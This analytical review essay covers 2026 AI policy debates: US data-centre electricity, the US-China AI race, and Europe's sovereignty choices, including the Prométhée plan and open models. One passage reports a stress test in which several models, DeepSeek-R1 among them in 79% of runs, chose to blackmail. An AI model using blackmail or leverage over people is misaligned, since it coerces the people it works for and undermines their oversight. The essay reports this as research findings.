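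The closest thing to a position on the American offer is *L’IA ne sera pas l’abondance, mais la rareté* (Leicht, 2026), published in May 2026. It says that current AI strategies all assume the best American AI will always be widely available, and calls this a fundamental mistake. Chatham House and Murphy both worry about the terms on which Washington will sell, while Anton Leicht doubts that the best products will stay on sale to everyone. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back its Mythos model. If Leicht is right, a European government could accept every American condition and still not get the most capable models.

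### Electricity in the State of the Union

The review's other relevant pieces from 2026 are mostly about the problems that the build-out causes in the United States. *Le discours sur l'état de l'Union de Donald Trump* (2026) is its editors' annotated translation of Trump's State of the Union address, published on 25 February, a few hours after he gave it. In the address, Trump acknowledges that many Americans fear that AI data centres will raise their electricity bills. He announces a pledge that big technology companies must meet their own energy needs, whereas at the Stargate launch he had presented building their own power plants as an option. He says the companies can build such plants, and predicts that prices will fall substantially in many places.

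In another passage he praises Melania Trump for promoting AI legislation and a national AI competition for students and teachers.

The editors comment on neither passage, though they explain the slogan "Drill, baby, drill" and a pun on the name of Barack Obama's health law. The pledge needed a note more than the pun did, because utilities usually recover the cost of new lines and power plants from all their customers, so households can end up paying for a data centre's connection. A company with its own plant avoids some of those costs, but it may still want the grid as a backup, and it competes with everyone else for gas. The translation also describes the pledge as protecting *contribuables*, or taxpayers, but Trump was talking about ratepayers, the people who pay electricity bills.

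### Data centres and the midterms

*Les centres de données vont-ils impacter les midterms ?* (Saillofest, 2026), published on 8 October, asks whether data centres will affect the midterm elections and suggests that candidates' positions on them could matter within individual states. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents worried that future AI systems could threaten humanity's survival. But in an Echelon Insights poll it also cites, only 8% of voters ranked AI among the country's two biggest problems, well behind the cost of living, corruption and jobs.

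Neither figure measures what people think of data centres. Developpez.com's *OpenAI veut rebaptiser ses centres de données « campus de calcul »* cites a later poll that comes closer, in which 54% of Americans considered AI data centres harmful to the environment.

Much of the opposition to data centres is local. When Stargate launched, Just Security noted that some communities were already resisting them, often because of their electricity and water use. Developpez.com reported that the protest movement was growing by the time OpenAI announced its Ohio site. An issue that few voters nationwide rank highly can still decide a vote in a town where a data centre is proposed.

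The day before the midterms, Hale (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to call data centres "compute campuses" (*OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*).

### "Super intelligence"

Trump had already started his own rebranding at the UN General Assembly in September, when he announced that official American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *La promotion par Trump de la super intelligence peine à convaincre* (2026) links the change to the unpopularity of data centres and to fears of more incidents involving AI agents. It also explains the odd wording in the November press release on chip exports.

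Saillofest reports that fifteen company heads attended Trump's "super intelligence" summit at the White House on 29 September, and that by 12 October only three seemed to have fully adopted the term. The tally is rough because full adoption is a matter of judgement, and two weeks is little time for a company to change its vocabulary.

The companies have good reason to hesitate, because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Son used it that way at the Stargate launch, when he predicted that artificial superintelligence would come after human-level AI. Trump's usage also covers ordinary chatbots, which leaves no convenient word for what Yampolskiy and others warn about.

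### Denmark, Finland and the limits of the grid

The third item, *Les réseaux peuvent-ils absorber les centres de données de l'IA ?* (Saillofest, 2026), from 19 November, is about whether electricity grids can cope with AI data centres. Its data centre figures come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published that day, and its national comparisons from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

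| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 93 large AI data centres that the agency tracks, September 2026 | 17 |
| The same 93 when complete | about 50 |
| Spain's peak electricity demand, 2025 | 40 |
| Italy's peak electricity demand | 50 |
| All the world's data centres today | about 120 |
| Further capacity the agency expects by 2030 | 120 |

The capacity of the 93 sites has grown tenfold in two years. More than three-quarters of the capacity added by 2030 would be for AI servers.

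In Denmark and Finland, the data centres that companies want to build would need far more power than the grid can supply at its peak. A grid must be able to meet peak demand, and data centres add to that peak because they run day and night, including on the coldest winter evenings. Both countries face the same limit on power that the White House wants to remove in the United States.

The comparisons with whole countries can overstate how much electricity data centres use, because capacity is the most a site can draw, not its average use. Grid operators still have to plan for that maximum.

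## The race with China and Europe's choices

The White House wants to build data centres quickly because it thinks it is in a race with China. The word "race" implies that there is one finish line, that whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage, and that anyone who slows down loses. Contributors to Le Grand Continent often use the word, but they disagree about how much of this is true.

### Is there a finish line?

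The most plausible way to win the AI race is to build an AI that does AI research better than people do. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Without that feedback loop, AI is more like electricity, which had no single winner and most benefited the countries that rewired their factories.

Beijing's main AI programme, the State Council's "AI Plus" blueprint of 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* by David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts. More than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by mid-2026. In *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, the former French diplomat Pierre Buhler (2026) writes that Chinese companies, cut off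 from Nvidia's best chips, have settled for models that are somewhat behind the frontier but cost about a tenth as much as American ones. Customers can also install them on their own servers. China could benefit greatly from such models even if it never has the best one.

Leads in AI have also been hard to keep. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers and so cheaply acquires much of that model's ability. But a country with a short lead can still do a lot of damage. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, gives cybersecurity as an example. If one country's AI finds flaws in everyone's software six months before its rivals' AI does, that country has six months to break in, even if the rivals then catch up completely.

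The Prométhée plan, a proposal for a French frontier AI laboratory, makes the review's most enthusiastic case for joining the race. Its argument depends on the leaders' advantage being valuable enough to justify spending €620 billion, but fragile enough for a newcomer to erase within three years. Both could be true, but that is much less likely if self-improving AI is close, because taking three years to catch up may then be too slow.

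Whether a country loses by slowing down depends on who would be hurt by an accident. If all that matters is who wins, each country should go as fast as it can, whatever the other does. If an accident would hurt both, each may prefer to slow down as long as the other does too, and the main difficulty is checking that it has. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had all called for slower research at the frontier, according to Sacha Halter in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026). In June, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, was already suspicious of American companies asking for regulation, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up, Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported. Mensch has an interest too, since he runs one of those competitors, but a rule that froze the current ranking would benefit the leading companies.

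### The Party's grip

Halter's article, published on 21 September, is an annotated translation of a text that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had published eight days earlier in an outlet of the country's internet regulator. Halter argues that Beijing sees the AI race as inseparable from keeping the Communist Party in control. He contrasts American and European leaders, who were publicly worrying about runaway AI, with Chinese leaders and technology bosses, who had said little about it. He thinks the Party worries above all that AI could weaken its hold on politics.

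Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and wants China to rely on itself, with innovation as the driving force and security, including the security of the regime, as the minimum requirement. In Cowhig's summary, Chen's ministry fears networks of AI accounts that sound human, adapt to their audience and are cheap enough for an adversary to run on an industrial scale. Such networks could threaten the Party's "leadership and governing position". Chen also accuses "hostile forces" of using generative AI to invent political rumours, according to Noovo Info's *Le chef du renseignement chinois alerte sur les dangers de l’IA* (2026).

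Chinese regulation also supports Halter's argument. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to ensure their answers uphold "core socialist values", a political requirement that developers in the United States do not face.

However, Chen's views are weak evidence of what the whole leadership thinks. His job is to protect the Party from its enemies, so he would probably write about political threats whatever the technology. But he also warns of weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), and many Western security officials would agree with him on that. A similar text from the ministry in charge of industry would be better evidence.

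The thesis would be hard to defend if Beijing gave up political control to help its developers move faster. It has given up a little. The final 2023 rules were milder than the draft and exempted models that companies had not released to the public. But Beijing relaxed the rules only where ordinary users would not notice, which is roughly what Halter would predict.

### Does a lag keep China safe?

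Four days later, as Xi's visit to the United States ended, the review published a short item, *La Chine et les États-Unis peuvent-ils s'accorder sur la sécurité de l'IA ?* (Bloj, 2026), on whether the two countries could agree on how to manage AI's risks while continuing to develop it. According to the item, both tend to put safety second. The Trump administration treats the race as a matter of national security, because a Chinese victory would give Beijing a large strategic advantage. Some Chinese researchers think the safety of the most advanced models is less urgent for them because their laboratories are behind.

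Bloj takes this last view from a *Wall Street Journal* report whose headline presented China as also fearing that AI could be deadly but wanting to catch up with the United States first. This is hard to reconcile with Halter's account, in which China worries mainly about the Party. Both accounts can be right if Chinese researchers fear runaway AI while the security ministry fears rumours.

Bloj makes a good point in reply to the Chinese researchers: a lag in capabilities doesn't guarantee a lag in incidents. An AI system can cause an accident without being the best in the world if it is capable enough to do harm and connected to something important. The blackmail experiment that Storchan annotated for the review offers some support, although it was a stress test and not an accident. One of the 16 models tested was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was not the most capable of its day, and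 it chose blackmail in 79% of runs.

Open-weight models, which Chinese companies often release, make the problem worse because nobody can switch them off after an incident once thousands of people have downloaded them. A company can still switch off a model that it runs only on its own servers.

If serious incidents kept happening only with the two or three most capable models, the Chinese researchers would have the stronger argument, because they would have time to learn from American mistakes. But a few years without reported accidents in China would prove little, because the authorities there could keep an accident out of the news.

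US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up any AI development to make that promise. An agreement to slow frontier AI development would be much harder to reach, because each government would have to trust the other about what goes on inside its data centres. The disputes over AI remained unresolved after the September summit.

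### The June cut-off

Europe gained its own reason to rethink the race on 12 June 2026, when the White House restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. According to Buhler, the ban covered even foreign citizens in the United States. European companies that had started to build on these models lost access overnight but have since regained it.

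Leicht had warned of such limits in the review weeks earlier. Buhler quotes the researcher Agathe Demarais, who thought Washington had done more to make Chinese models appealing than Beijing could have hoped. A European company can keep running a downloaded Chinese model whatever either government decides.

In mid-September the review published two very different answers, two days apart.

### What €620 billion would buy

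The more ambitious one is *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Claret-Trentelivres, Doan and colleagues, 2026). Claret-Trentelivres and colleagues had launched their Prométhée plan in the review on 8 July, less than four weeks after the cut-off. They wanted France to join the race seriously within three years and so gain strategic independence and the profits of frontier AI. In July they said only that this would take several hundred billion euros of private money, from French savings and foreign investors. *Le prix de l'indépendance*, published in September, puts the total at €620 billion over three years, explains how France might raise it, and calls the plan entirely realistic.

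Other sums show how large that is. The French figures for June 2026 come from Journal du Net's *Le ministre de l'Economie Roland Lescure annonce une mobilisation record* (2026) and Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), and the American figure comes from Buhler.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prométhée plan, over three years | €620 billion |
| AI investment in France that Macron announced in February 2025 | €109 billion |
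| Extra private money for French innovation, a record, June 2026 | €13 billion |
| Extra French government money for AI, June 2026 | €0.655 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 alone | about $720 billion |

The plan would cost about €207 billion a year, or roughly 7% of French GDP. French households own more than €6 trillion in financial assets, and the whole plan would take about a tenth of that, or less with foreign investors. But much of that money is in bank accounts and life insurance because people want it to be safe, and they would need a very good reason to move it into an AI laboratory.

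The return is therefore the most important assumption. If two-thirds of the €620 billion went on chips that lasted five years, the chips would lose more than €80 billion in value each year. The laboratory would need that much revenue from its customers to cover the loss, before paying any researchers.

The cost of computing power matters nearly as much. Doan and Storchan, who helped write the plan, had already addressed it in a February 2025 note with Levy for the review's think tank. The three thought France should have at least 5 to 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2028, a tenth of the American total. They also estimated that a target of 20 GW would cost €250–300 billion, or at most €15 billion per gigawatt. That estimate now looks far too low. In September 2025 OpenAI put the cost of Stargate's nearly 7 GW at more than $400 billion, or nearly $60 billion per gigawatt including the chips.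 At that price, €620 billion would buy about 12 GW.

France could come close to powering that, though few other European countries could consider it. France's net electricity exports averaged about 10 GW in 2024, thanks largely to its nuclear plants.

Critics replied to the July version within weeks. Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026) objected that the plan lacked funding, depended on foreign technology and risked letting American giants capture the value. Dependence is the most damaging objection, because the plan is meant to secure independence. Nvidia has 90% of the market for the chips that train AI models. A French laboratory would spend hundreds of billions of euros on American chips, and Washington could stop the deliveries halfway through.

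Relying on American chips may be safer than relying on American models, but only for a time. The June decision cut off a service that European companies were using that day, whereas a ban on chip exports would leave France with every chip it had already installed. After about five years, the laboratory would need new chips and Washington's permission to buy them.

More broadly, Buhler thinks American companies are too far ahead in scale and speed for anyone to catch up. The four in the table will spend more this year than Prométhée would in three. A French laboratory would only have to match the best single laboratory, since much of the four companies' spending serves cloud customers around the world. That is easier, but still very hard for a country whose record for mobilising private money for innovation is €13 billion.

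### Choosing what to depend on

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University and author of *The Brussels Effect*, also starts from the June cut-off but draws a more modest conclusion. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, she writes that one sudden decision showed that depending on American frontier AI is extremely damaging. She proposes selective sovereignty, between full independence and vassalage. In *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, Bradford (2026) argues that Europe has considerable leverage and should use it to create a new kind of international cooperation.

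Europe has to choose what to prioritise, and one sensible test is what would happen if a foreign supplier stopped delivering. Rented models and cloud services could stop immediately, while installed chips and downloaded models would keep working. By that test, Europe should first secure its sensitive data, cloud services and ability to run good models on its own soil. It could keep buying American chips, preferably with some in reserve.

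European governments have begun to reduce their reliance on foreign technology suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service is replacing the American data company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and Xinhua quotes the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, as refusing "new strategic dependencies" in digital technology. The European Commission has awarded €180 million in data storage contracts to four European companies. In June it proposed a law that would grade AI and cloud systems on four levels of sovereignty, so that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

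None of this gives Europe a frontier model, which is what it lost in June. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, writes in a brief on the proposed law that Europe "cannot procure or certify its way to frontier capability". Europe stays exposed to the next cut-off if it leaves frontier models off its list, but needs something like Prométhée's budget if it includes them.

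Bradford could reply that Europe can secure access to technology it doesn't own if cutting off that access would also hurt the United States. ICLE itself recommends making the dependence mutual by having enough computing power in Europe, under European law. ASML's lithography machines already provide some leverage, but Buhler notes that neither Europe nor the Netherlands has a legal tool comparable to American export controls. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but it can't forbid a Taiwanese factory to sell chips to Americans on the grounds that a Dutch machine made them. Selective sovereignty would be more convincing if Europe created a comparable legal tool.

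### Open models after DeepSeek

A cheaper option for Europe would be to build on models that anyone can download. Benjamin Pajot (2025) made this case in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute Ifri dated 26 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He saw R1 as a significant optimisation of existing techniques rather than a revolution, and doubted some of the figures DeepSeek had published. But he questioned an economic model based only on the race for computing power, because a company with 143 employees had shaken Silicon Valley. He thought Europe could find its own path through open innovation, in a competition "far from being a zero-sum game".

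DeepSeek's example supports his point. Its techniques built on other companies' research, notably Meta's open Llama models, and it trained on Nvidia chips, as EUISS (2025), the EU's security studies institute, pointed out in July. DeepSeek then released R1 for others to use, including Americans.

Pajot's doubts about the race for computing power have held up less well. In February 2025, Doan and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. They argued that frontier companies would not cut their spending, because training costs were growing about 2.4-fold a year. They were right. By their count, the big American technology companies spent a little over $100 billion on data centres and computing power in 2024. Four of those companies will spend about $720 billion on capital projects in 2026.

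The June cut-off and the low price of Chinese models have given Europe more reason to want open models than it had when Pajot wrote. But although open models are free to download, the companies that run them in Europe are usually American. Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and the German translation company DeepL has partnered with Amazon's cloud business. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) cite both deals in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* to argue that even when European AI companies succeed, the value tends to go to American laboratories and cloud providers.

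Ifri (2025) suggested in a paper on European AI start-ups that Europe should focus less on owning the underlying technology and more on adapting it to industries where Europe is already strong. European start-ups benefit from the fierce competition among American companies to supply models. The danger is what economists including Jean Tirole call the middle technology trap, in which research money goes into small improvements to mature products. Buhler finds that Europe is deep in this trap. Eleven of the world's 50 largest corporate research budgets are European, but the car industry accounts for 58% of their spending. Volkswagen spent €20 billion on research in 2024, four times as much as SAP, Europe's largest software company. Open models would make it cheaper for Volkswagen to use AI, but they wouldn't create another European software company of SAP's size.
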